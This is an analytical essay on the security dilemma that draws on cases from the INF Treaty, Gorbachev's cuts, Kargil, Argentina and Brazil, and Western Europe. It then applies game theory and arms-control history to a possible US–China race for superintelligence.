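In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. From 1983 the United States responded by deploying cruise missiles and Pershing IIs there. The Pershings could hit Soviet territory within about ten minutes. On 8 December 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the superpowers had never before agreed to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapons or to allow such extensive inspections.

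The two governments destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. The Federation of American Scientists counts 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, so the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many. By June 1994, American inspectors had carried out 749 inspections at former Soviet sites, and Soviet and Russian inspectors had carried out 554 at American sites. Still, both sides could hit the same targets with longer-range missiles, and the treaty did not remove the Soviet tanks from Eastern Europe.

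Gorbachev turned to the tanks a year later. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would do so "unilaterally", without waiting for talks in Vienna on conventional forces, according to the extracts in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988). The US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) compares his promises with what Soviet forces had done by 1 September 1989, slightly less than halfway through the period. The table gives its findings.

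| Cut | Promised | Done by September 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks withdrawn from Eastern Europe | 5,300 | Up to 2,800 |
| Tank divisions withdrawn from Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
| All tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Artillery in the same area | 8,500 | 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft in the same area | 800 | 530 |

The choice of units to cut mattered more than the number of men. Half a million men were only about a tenth of the Soviet forces, but a surprise attack on West Germany would have depended on the tank divisions in Eastern Europe. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, calculated that the six divisions Gorbachev promised to withdraw were more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions known to be in the region. He also promised to withdraw the units that specialised in assault landings and river crossings.

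Soviet forces did not do everything their spokesmen had said. They sent the withdrawn tanks home to replace older models instead of destroying them, and they enlarged artillery battalions in the remaining divisions from 18 guns to 24. The National Intelligence Council nevertheless judged that the withdrawal was real and would leave a force designed mainly for defence, though still capable of smaller attacks.

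### How the West responded

The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, has collected records of the speech and its reception. Gorbachev told his advisers that he wanted a "Fulton in reverse", a speech that would undo Winston Churchill's 1946 speech in Fulton, Missouri, about an iron curtain across Europe. The New York Times compared his vision to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the speech "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle".

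Officials were much cooler. Some American military sources feared that this "gift" would lull allies into cutting their own defences, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988). In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. It added that a shortage of recruits was already making such a large army hard to maintain. President-elect George H. W. Bush, who met Gorbachev that day, said he would need "a little time to review the issues". His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, opposed an early summit because he thought the resulting goodwill would weaken Western resolve.

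The National Security Archive blames this caution for the loss of at least a year of arms reductions. The complaint is fair in hindsight, but in December 1988 the cuts were only promises. The caution was harder to defend by the following September, when American intelligence had confirmed that half the tanks had left.

Wendt expected unrewarded concessions to be short-lived, but Gorbachev kept making them even though he got little from the American government for most of 1989. One explanation, from his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, is that the world's response to the speech changed Gorbachev. Once recognized as a world leader, he could be "faster and surer in shaking off the fetters of the past". This fits Wendt's claim that states, or at least their leaders, come to see themselves as others treat them, although the treatment came more from newspapers and crowds than from the rival government.

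### Decline or new thinking?

Another explanation for his persistence is that he could not afford to stop. The American political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic decline pushed the Soviet Union into retreat and largely produced the new ideas. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s defence took 15 to 20 per cent of national output, at least four times the American share. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American factories made more than 8.6 million, when weapons were coming to depend on electronics.

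The Soviet Union usually responded to a technological gap by holding down consumption and putting more resources into military research, as it had done to build hydrogen bombs and missiles in the 1950s. Brooks and Wohlforth contend that this no longer worked, because Western companies were sharing research costs and spreading production across many countries, especially in fields with military uses, and the Soviet Union had shut itself out. This helps explain why Gorbachev opened up to the West as well as cutting back.

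Much of their evidence concerns timing. At first Gorbachev raised military spending, escalated the war in Afghanistan and sent more arms to Soviet allies. He moved towards unilateral cuts only in 1988, when the budget deficit had reached 8.8 per cent of output, up from 2.4 per cent in 1986. He had already warned the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Conservative colleagues such as Yegor Ligachev, who did not share his new thinking, also wanted to spend less on the Soviet empire.

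The timing does not fit this explanation neatly. Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors and unequal missile cuts in 1987, before the deficit was at its worst. His predecessors also knew about the decline. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues restrained military spending and decided against invading Poland in 1980–81 because they could not bear the burden, but they did not try to persuade the West that it had nothing to fear.

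Declining states can also respond in very different ways. Wohlforth argues that, under standard realist theories, a weakening Soviet Union would do best to appease the stronger superpower. Copeland, also a realist, expects the greatest danger when one state is losing ground to another, since it may prefer to fight before it gets weaker. Britain lost ground to Germany before 1914, and Brooks and Wohlforth note that it too cut back its commitments and sought better relations with growing rivals. But it also kept outbuilding the German navy, and the two countries were at war by August 1914. If decline can lead to either reconciliation or an arms race, something else must explain which one follows.

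In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, Robert English criticised Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material explanations and leaving out the influence of the "new thinkers", the reformers around Gorbachev. Part of the argument was about whether Soviet hard-liners had a workable alternative, which Brooks and Wohlforth addressed in their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*. North Korea has kept a huge army through much deeper poverty, so a government can choose to keep up its military despite economic hardship. But unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea has not tried to match the United States weapon for weapon.

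The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wendt put the Soviet Union's failure to keep up with the West first among the reasons Leninist ideas lost their hold, alongside the government's falling legitimacy at home and Western reassurance that nobody meant to invade. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that material pressure always leaves some uncertainty for ideas to resolve. Decline is the better explanation of why Soviet leaders wanted relief, but explaining why they sought it by removing the forces that most frightened Western Europe requires Gorbachev's realisation that those forces were frightening.

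### Were the cuts a signal?

Kydd interprets the same Soviet concessions as costly signals that gradually reassured Western leaders. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the economic one. If poverty would have forced any Soviet government to cut its army, the cuts were evidence of its poverty but not much evidence of its aims.

A example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an American official in 1988 thinks that a peaceful Soviet government and an aggressive one are equally likely. If the Soviet economy were healthy, 80 per cent of peaceful governments and 10 per cent of aggressive ones might make such cuts. Seeing the cuts would then raise the official's confidence that the government was peaceful from 50 to 89 per cent. But if the economy were so weak that 90 per cent of peaceful governments and 60 per cent of aggressive ones would make the cuts, his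 confidence would rise only to 60 per cent. The Heritage Foundation made a version of this argument in its remark about recruits.

Two facts still support part of Kydd's explanation. A bankrupt aggressor could have saved money by disbanding units deep inside the Soviet Union and keeping its tanks near West Germany, so Gorbachev's choice of which units to cut revealed more about his intentions than the size of the cut did. He also let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989 without sending in the army. By then, though, the West had less need to know what he wanted, because he was losing the means to attack.

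The balance of economic power had changed, as had the Soviet leadership and its view of the West, and then the position of the armies. The two sides still lived under anarchy and could still destroy each other with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so nobody can know whether trust between the original rivals would have lasted. It did not last between the United States and Russia. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and withdrew from it in 2019.

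### Détente, the same rivals a decade earlier

The superpowers had tried to relax their rivalry before. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited missile defences, an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and a statement of principles in which each promised not to seek one-sided advantages. By 1980 this attempt had collapsed. The Soviet Union had helped arm the winning side in Angola's civil war, deployed SS-20 missiles and invaded Afghanistan, and President Jimmy Carter had asked the Senate to delay a vote on the next arms treaty.

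Each government had understood the bargain differently. Soviet leaders thought the United States had accepted them as equals, and to them equality included the right to support revolutions abroad, just as the Americans supported their own friends. American leaders thought the Soviet Union had agreed to restraint everywhere. After the 1973 war, they did their best to keep Soviet diplomats out of the Middle East, which Soviet leaders could fairly call seeking a one-sided advantage.

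The agreements also left most of the military danger in place. The launcher freeze did not limit warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, which made striking first more attractive. Neither side withdrew the conventional forces that the other feared.

The comparison is unusually useful because the two states and the anarchy were the same in both periods. Brooks and Wohlforth can explain the difference by power. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one in 1970, at 57 per cent of its size, and a state that thinks it is catching up has little reason to retreat. A constructivist can answer that Gorbachev abandoned the Leninist belief in a lasting conflict with capitalism, which Brezhnev still held. Both relative power and Soviet leaders' beliefs changed between 1972 and 1988, so the comparison shows that anarchy did not settle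 the outcome, but not which change mattered more.

### Why reassurance usually fails

Few attempts at reassurance get as far as Gorbachev's. Evan Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state must usually leave itself more exposed to attack to prove its motives are peaceful, because small, safe gestures are unconvincing.

Jervis was most hopeful about a world where defence is stronger than attack and observers can tell the two apart. Montgomery thinks reassurance is hard even there. When defence works better, aggressive states also buy defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't prove good intentions. A state must also make large cuts to show that it means no harm. For example, if an attacker needs three times as many tanks as the defender and both sides have 1,000, neither can attack, so a state that scraps 100 tanks reveals almost nothing about its intentions.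 Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

His three cases are the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies. In 1906 the British government dropped one of the four large warships it had planned for that year, which was too small a step to impress Germany. A larger cut would have been reckless for an island that imported much of its food.

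Between 1955 and 1958, by his own figures, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces from about 5.8 million to 3.6 million, a reduction four times as large as the one Gorbachev announced. The cuts reassured hardly anyone in Washington. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, said he would rather have Soviet soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. Khrushchev was replacing men with nuclear missiles, had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, and from 1958 was threatening the Western position in Berlin. Gorbachev cut fewer men but also gave up forces and threats of this kind.

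Nuclear weapons also made Gorbachev's concessions less dangerous than they looked, since no enemy could safely invade the Soviet Union however few tanks it kept. Brooks and Wohlforth mention this protection but add that it had not changed in the 1980s and so cannot explain the timing of the concessions.

### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler wrote *Trusting Enemies* (2018) partly because suspicious leaders can explain away almost any signal. He argues that leaders must come to trust each other as people before they can read each other's signals accurately, reversing the usual order, in which signals build trust. This trust develops mainly face to face, through a process he calls bonding. Bonding requires each leader to see the other as a human being and to find that some of their interests coincide.

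Reagan and Gorbachev are Wheeler's main example of success. They met at Geneva in 1985 and at Reykjavik in 1986, where they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but parted without an agreement. A year later they signed the INF Treaty. Wheeler's theory helps explain why Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, trusted Gorbachev sooner than many of his officials did. It also fits the pause in US-Soviet diplomacy in 1989, since Bush and his advisers had to form their own judgement of Gorbachev.

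Meetings can also mislead leaders. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first talk with Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that Hitler would keep his word. Wheeler does not claim that every meeting produces trust, but a leader in a meeting cannot easily tell whether he has formed a bond with his rival or been deceived.

The meeting at Lahore exposed another weakness. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 20 February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, crossed the border by bus to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. The next day they signed the Lahore Declaration, which committed them to reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war and stepping up talks on all their disputes, including Kashmir. Their officials agreed that each country would warn the other before testing ballistic missiles.

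Pakistani soldiers were already moving, or preparing to move, into mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May. The fighting lasted until late July and killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and hundreds of Pakistanis. On 4 July, under pressure from President Bill Clinton, Sharif agreed to a withdrawal. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who had planned the operation with a few other generals, overthrew Sharif in October.

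How much Sharif knew in February is still in dispute. If he knew little, the two prime ministers may have trusted each other with good reason, and the mistake was to treat Sharif's intentions as Pakistan's. If he knew a lot, Vajpayee misjudged him. Tang would call a state that sends troops to take territory malign, so reassurance may never have been able to resolve this conflict. On any of these readings, trust between leaders protects a country only as far as the leaders control their armed forces.

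### Argentina and Brazil

Civilian control of the armed forces was also at issue in South America, where the outcome was much better. In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule and competed for regional influence. Each developed nuclear technology that international inspectors could not fully examine, including uranium enrichment plants, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs.

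The two governments opened up to each other in steps over more than a decade:

- **1979–80:** They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river and signed a first agreement on nuclear cooperation.
- **November 1985:** The civilian presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu and set up a joint group on nuclear policy.
- **1987–88:** Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which it had built in secret, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's at Aramar.
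- **November 1990:** Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, renounced nuclear explosives and announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material.
- **July 1991:** A treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC.
- **December 1991:** Both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which added international inspections. It took effect in March 1994.

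Under ABACC, Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check plants in each other's countries. In Kydd's terms this is a very efficient signal, because a government with a bomb programme would lose the secrecy it depended on, while a government without one gives up little beyond some commercial privacy.

There was still no authority above the two states that could make them keep their promises. Democracy is the most popular explanation for the change, but military governments made the first agreements, so democracy only sped up the process. Elected presidents did have a reason to bring their officers' nuclear projects under control, and in September 1990 Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug at Cachimbo, apparently for a nuclear test. Both countries were also deep in debt and wanted foreign credit and technology. After losing the Falklands war in 1982, Argentina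 had more reason to worry about Britain than about Brazil, which had supported its claim to the islands.

The inspections fit the signalling theory better than anything in the superpower case, and the steady change in how the two countries saw each other fits Wendt's theory. A serious limitation of the case is that they got out of the dilemma while it was still fairly mild. They had not fought a war against each other since the nineteenth century, and neither government seems to have decided to build a bomb.

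### Western Europe and its American protector

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, yet within about two decades of the last one, war between them had become almost unthinkable. Western Europe had become a security community, an idea that Booth and Wheeler take from the political scientist Karl Deutsch.

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the first step, putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Besides its economic purpose, the plan meant that neither country could build up its arms industry without the other noticing.

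Fiammenghi would credit American protection instead, since American troops in West Germany guarded France against the Germans as well as the Soviet Union. Wendt acknowledged the related objection that cooperation within the West might depend on its rivalry with the East. Both objections are strong for the 1950s, when French leaders accepted German rearmament only with American and British troops on the continent.

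American protection was not enough to create a security community between Greece and Turkey. They joined NATO together in 1952 and had the same American guarantee, but they came close to war in 1974, 1987 and 1996. Rivals do not always need a protector to make peace, either. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, the two agreed to dismantle fortresses along their border, and they have been at peace ever since, although no great power protected them.

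The end of the Cold War partly tested whether peace between France and Germany depended on a common enemy or on American protection. In 1990 Mearsheimer warned that if the superpowers withdrew from Europe, the old rivalries there could return. The Soviet threat then disappeared, and American forces in Europe fell from about 300,000 to roughly 100,000 by the mid-1990s. France and Germany did not begin arming against each other, and both later ended or suspended conscription. This counts against the common-enemy explanation but leaves the role of American protection unsettled, because some American forces stayed. Most plausibly, American power made it safe for France and Germany to begin cooperating, and decades of cooperation have since given them their own reasons to continue.

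### How much a handful of cases can prove

These five attempts differ in many ways at once.

| Attempt | New leaders shortly before | Severe economic strain | Outside protector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States and Soviet Union, 1970s** | United States | Neither | No | Hostility returned by 1980 |
| **United States and Soviet Union, 1985–91** | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | No | Rivalry ended, then one side dissolved |
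| **Argentina and Brazil, 1979–94** | Both | Both | No | Lasting cooperation |
| **France and Germany after 1945** | Both | Both | Yes | Security community |
| **India and Pakistan, 1999** | Both | Pakistan | No | War within months |

New leaders and economic strain are present in all three successes, but also in the India-Pakistan failure. A column for civilian control of the army could explain that failure, and another for the balance of power could explain the first failure. With five cases and this many possible causes, a theorist can always find a combination that fits.

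We also cannot tell from these cases how often reassurance works. Even in a random sample, three successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. These cases are not a random sample, because scholars study them for their dramatic endings. Quiet offers that the other side ignored leave few traces, and a state that trusted an aggressor and lost tends to be recorded as a victim of conquest rather than as a case of failed reassurance. The cases are also not independent, since the Western European case took place within the Cold War.

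One clear success would refute the claim that escape is impossible, but critics can find a reason to reject each apparent success. If Tang is right about Soviet intentions, at least the early Cold War was not a true security dilemma. Argentina and Brazil had little to fear, and the West Europeans had a protector. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato argues against escape only for great powers, which he says are always under the dilemma and almost invariably compete. Of the apparent successes, only the American-Soviet case involved two great powers facing each other without a protector, and the Soviet Union was collapsing.

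The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the idea that anarchy always keeps armed rivals afraid of each other. It is much weaker on the case that matters most to pessimists, two great powers of similar strength that each want only safety. There is not yet a clear example of such a pair building lasting trust.

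## Would a national or allied project to control advanced AI create a security dilemma?

The United States and China are great powers with no protector. Since 2024, several American writers have proposed that the US government take charge of the most advanced artificial intelligence before China does, or have predicted that it will. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass those people. Experts disagree about how close AGI is, and a few say it already exists, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

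### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into an effort serving the national security state. The government could work with the laboratories through defence contracts, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, instead of nationalising them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and electric power.

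Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition that included Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. That precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, because in 1946 Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

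The US president may already have the legal powers for such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive force companies to accept defence contracts and gives it control over the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used the Act to monopolise the necessary computing power could in effect ban anyone else from training the most advanced models. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

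Aschenbrenner says some form of government AI project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, which private firms developed and still mostly supply to many customers besides the government. This is a good answer to the claim that every strategic technology ends up in state hands, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner's own argument, because he thinks a few months' lead in AI could disarm a country's rivals, and no country ever expected that of electricity.

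### Why its backers call it defensive

The backers worry first about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Anyone who copied a finished model's files would have the model itself, so Aschenbrenner thinks only a government could protect one. He also expects the project to use superintelligence first to defend against new kinds of hacking, drone swarms and engineered diseases.

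His other main argument is about accidents, since engineers may fail to control systems much more capable than themselves. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country could stop for six months to check its work if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. In his view, a lead therefore protects everyone, including the countries that are behind.

In the same essay, Aschenbrenner argues that even against a nuclear power, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects that better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile,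 giving the leader "complete dominance".

This is a security dilemma in nearly the form Herz described. The lead that would make Americans feel safe would also leave China without a working nuclear deterrent. The conflict is also more than a misunderstanding. If each country feels safe only when it is ahead, this is what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma.

### Sabotage as a response

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to attack such a project before it succeeds. Much like Waltz, they start from self-help, the idea that states must provide for their own security. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so the state has a reason to stop it.

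"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of advanced AI. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state would begin with espionage and go on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait for the United States to dictate terms.

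They think this threat of sabotage already exists and can keep the peace, provided that states make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. But preparing for sabotage could easily create another security dilemma. Suppose Chinese engineers find hostile code in the control system of a power station near a data centre. The Americans may have planted it to stop a dangerous training run, or to black out a city at the start of a war over Taiwan. The code may look the same in both cases until someone uses it.

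Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would attack a rival's AI project. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop it, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over work that looks harmless. They think a state might attack if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The threat of attack is therefore most believable in a crisis, when acting on it would be more dangerous than early sabotage.

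In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify three ways the United States might race to build superintelligence without provoking an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely for a project that needs enormous buildings and power supplies. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave either side any time for safety.

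Their argument also shows how protection against theft, which is about as defensive as a measure can be, can frighten a rival and could bring an attack closer. If Chinese spies can read the laboratories' secrets, China can keep pace and has less reason to attack. If the project shuts the spies out, China loses both the secrets and its best view of what the Americans are doing.

### Tang's tests

A race for advanced AI would easily meet Tang's conditions of anarchy and a build-up of power, since AI would help either country attack as well as defend. His remaining condition is that neither side means to threaten the other, and whether the race would meet it depends on which project a government builds.

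A government that guarded its laboratories and used its models to repair its own software would meet this condition. One that sought a monopoly to dictate terms would not, even if it acted out of fear, because Tang judges states by the means they choose. Aschenbrenner's plan falls between the two. He wants the United States to promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept its terms. Those countries would have to give up their own superintelligence projects, and he expects the United States to use its power to enforce this rule if necessary. If enforcement meant preparing to disarm China unless it agreed, the plan would fail Tang's test even if the promise were sincere.

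The test applies to China too, and Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If China wants superintelligence for conquest, there is no security dilemma in Tang's sense, and an American lead would be a sensible defence. If it wants only to avoid being at another country's mercy, the American project could create the competitor it was meant to stay ahead of. Booth and Wheeler would say that American leaders face a dilemma in either case until they know which is true.

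### What China would see

Chinese leaders would face a dilemma of interpretation over the American project, and advanced AI would make it unusually hard to resolve. A model that finds software flaws helps its owner both to repair its own systems and to break into someone else's. Booth and Wheeler found the same ambiguity in missile defence, but a missile shield is a single kind of weapon. A superintelligence could speed up work on every kind of weapon at once, so a promise about any particular one would do little to reassure them.

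Progress is also hard to measure. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise, so two governments with the same information could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect work on superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and because satellites can spot large data centres. Satellites can show a data centre's size and power use, but not how good the model inside has become or what its owners want it for.

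Even if inspectors could identify a superintelligence project, they might not be able to tell whether it was meant for defence or attack. This matters most if attackers have the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think they often do, because cures take longer to develop than diseases and power and water systems may run for years on software with known flaws. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is harder to attack. Where attack is easier than defence and rivals cannot tell which one a project is for, they are in what Jervis calls a "doubly dangerous" world.

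Inspection might still allow states to trust an agreement not to build superintelligence, since inspectors would only have to establish whether a project existed. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Inspectors would learn fewer secrets if states kept military AI out of the data centres that train the largest models. But the agreement would be much harder to check if developers learned to train a superintelligence with far less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites.

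Outsiders could also see a permanent lead as domination without misunderstanding the project. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". They also report that Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which two countries with unequal arsenals stay at peace because each can still harm the other. An American lead of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would leave China vulnerable but not the United States, so a Chinese planner who read his essays could be alarmed without assuming the worst.

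### The Baruch Plan

Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win the AI race, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. He says the United States took this approach with nuclear weapons and that no other approach has worked.

The first American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, beginning with the uranium mines, and inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

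Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapon and destroy existing bombs within three months. To the Soviet government, the Baruch Plan looked like a way to preserve the American monopoly. Inspectors would learn where Soviet industry was, a United Nations majority friendly to Washington would judge any violations, and the Americans would keep their bombs until the final stage and would always know how to build more. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

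The Baruch Plan may never have had a chance, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any terms. Baruch could also argue that a country that disarmed first would have no protection if others cheated. But even a peaceful government could have raised the Soviet objection to the order of the steps, because it would have worried about giving up its programme while its rival kept the bomb.

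Aschenbrenner's offer would come at an even worse moment for the weaker side. In 1946 the Soviet Union could refuse and build its own bomb, which it tested three years later. Aschenbrenner wants to wait until China knows it cannot win, so China would have to rely on American promises it could no longer enforce. In Kydd's terms, the promise would be a weak signal, because a government that planned to exploit its lead would make it just as readily. The United States would have to send a costly signal earlier, while it still had something to lose by doing so.

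The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Aschenbrenner holds up as a success, opened for signature in 1968, after the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The superpowers agreed on it when each could already destroy the other, so it is poor evidence that a rival will accept terms from a country with a monopoly.

Baruch also proposed joint control. Hendrycks and colleagues mention his plan as a forerunner of proposals for an international AI laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN. They say policymakers have shown less interest in such a laboratory than in a national project. An international laboratory would remove the fear that one country would own the result. But its members would still have to settle who could veto its decisions and what would happen to a member that kept a secret project at home, the same questions that divided Baruch and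 Gromyko.

### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

A state that wins a race for superintelligence may still lose everything through an accident, unlike one that wins a race to build battleships. The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show what this risk changes if arming now means racing. In that game, each state got 4 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual arming, while a state that armed against a restrained rival got 5 and left the rival with 0. Racing now also carries a chance *q* of a catastrophe that leaves the racer with 0.

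Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 5(1 − *q*), while restraint is still worth 4. When *q* is above 1/5, restraint is the best response to restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Racing is still the best response to racing, because 2(1 − *q*) is more than 0, so each state needs some confidence that the other will show restraint.

Suppose *q* is 0.4 and *p* is the estimated chance that the rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*), or 1.2 + 1.8*p*. Restraint does at least as well as racing when 2.2*p* ≥ 1.2, or when *p* is at least about 55 per cent.

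| Chance of catastrophe (*q*) | Racing against a restrained rival | Both race | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | None is enough |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 | None is enough |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | Certainty |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |

Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion without calculating a risk. They call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that it is dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would be disastrous. Superintelligence could give one country such an advantage only by improving very fast, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it.

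The paper's payoff table seems to contain a slip. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and the payoffs are 2 and 0 if only one races. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, the table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, so restraint is always better and there is no dilemma. Giving the 2 to the racer produces the game the paper describes. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that sees more than a 1-in-9 chance of its rival holding back, so imperfect inspection could be enough. That threshold is low because the table values mutual restraint ten times as highly as a mutual race, and the governments concerned may not.

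The example above leaves out a great deal. It gives each state one decision, although a real race would last for years and each side could respond to what it saw. It ignores sabotage and treats each state as a single decision-maker. It also holds *q* fixed, although hurrying would probably raise it.

Another simplification is that a catastrophe harms only the racer. Suppose instead that an accident in either state would ruin both, and that the two states' accidents are independent. At *q* = 0.4, the chance that neither of two racers has an accident is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The payoff from mutual racing falls to 0.72, and the confidence a state needs in the other's restraint before choosing restraint itself falls from 55 to 42 per cent.

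In the example, catastrophe and domination by a rival are also equally bad, since both are worth 0. If a shared catastrophe were worth −5, a state that held back while its rival raced could expect 0.4 × −5 = −2. If it raced too, it could expect 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × −5, or about −2.5. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, because a second racer would mainly add a second chance of catastrophe.

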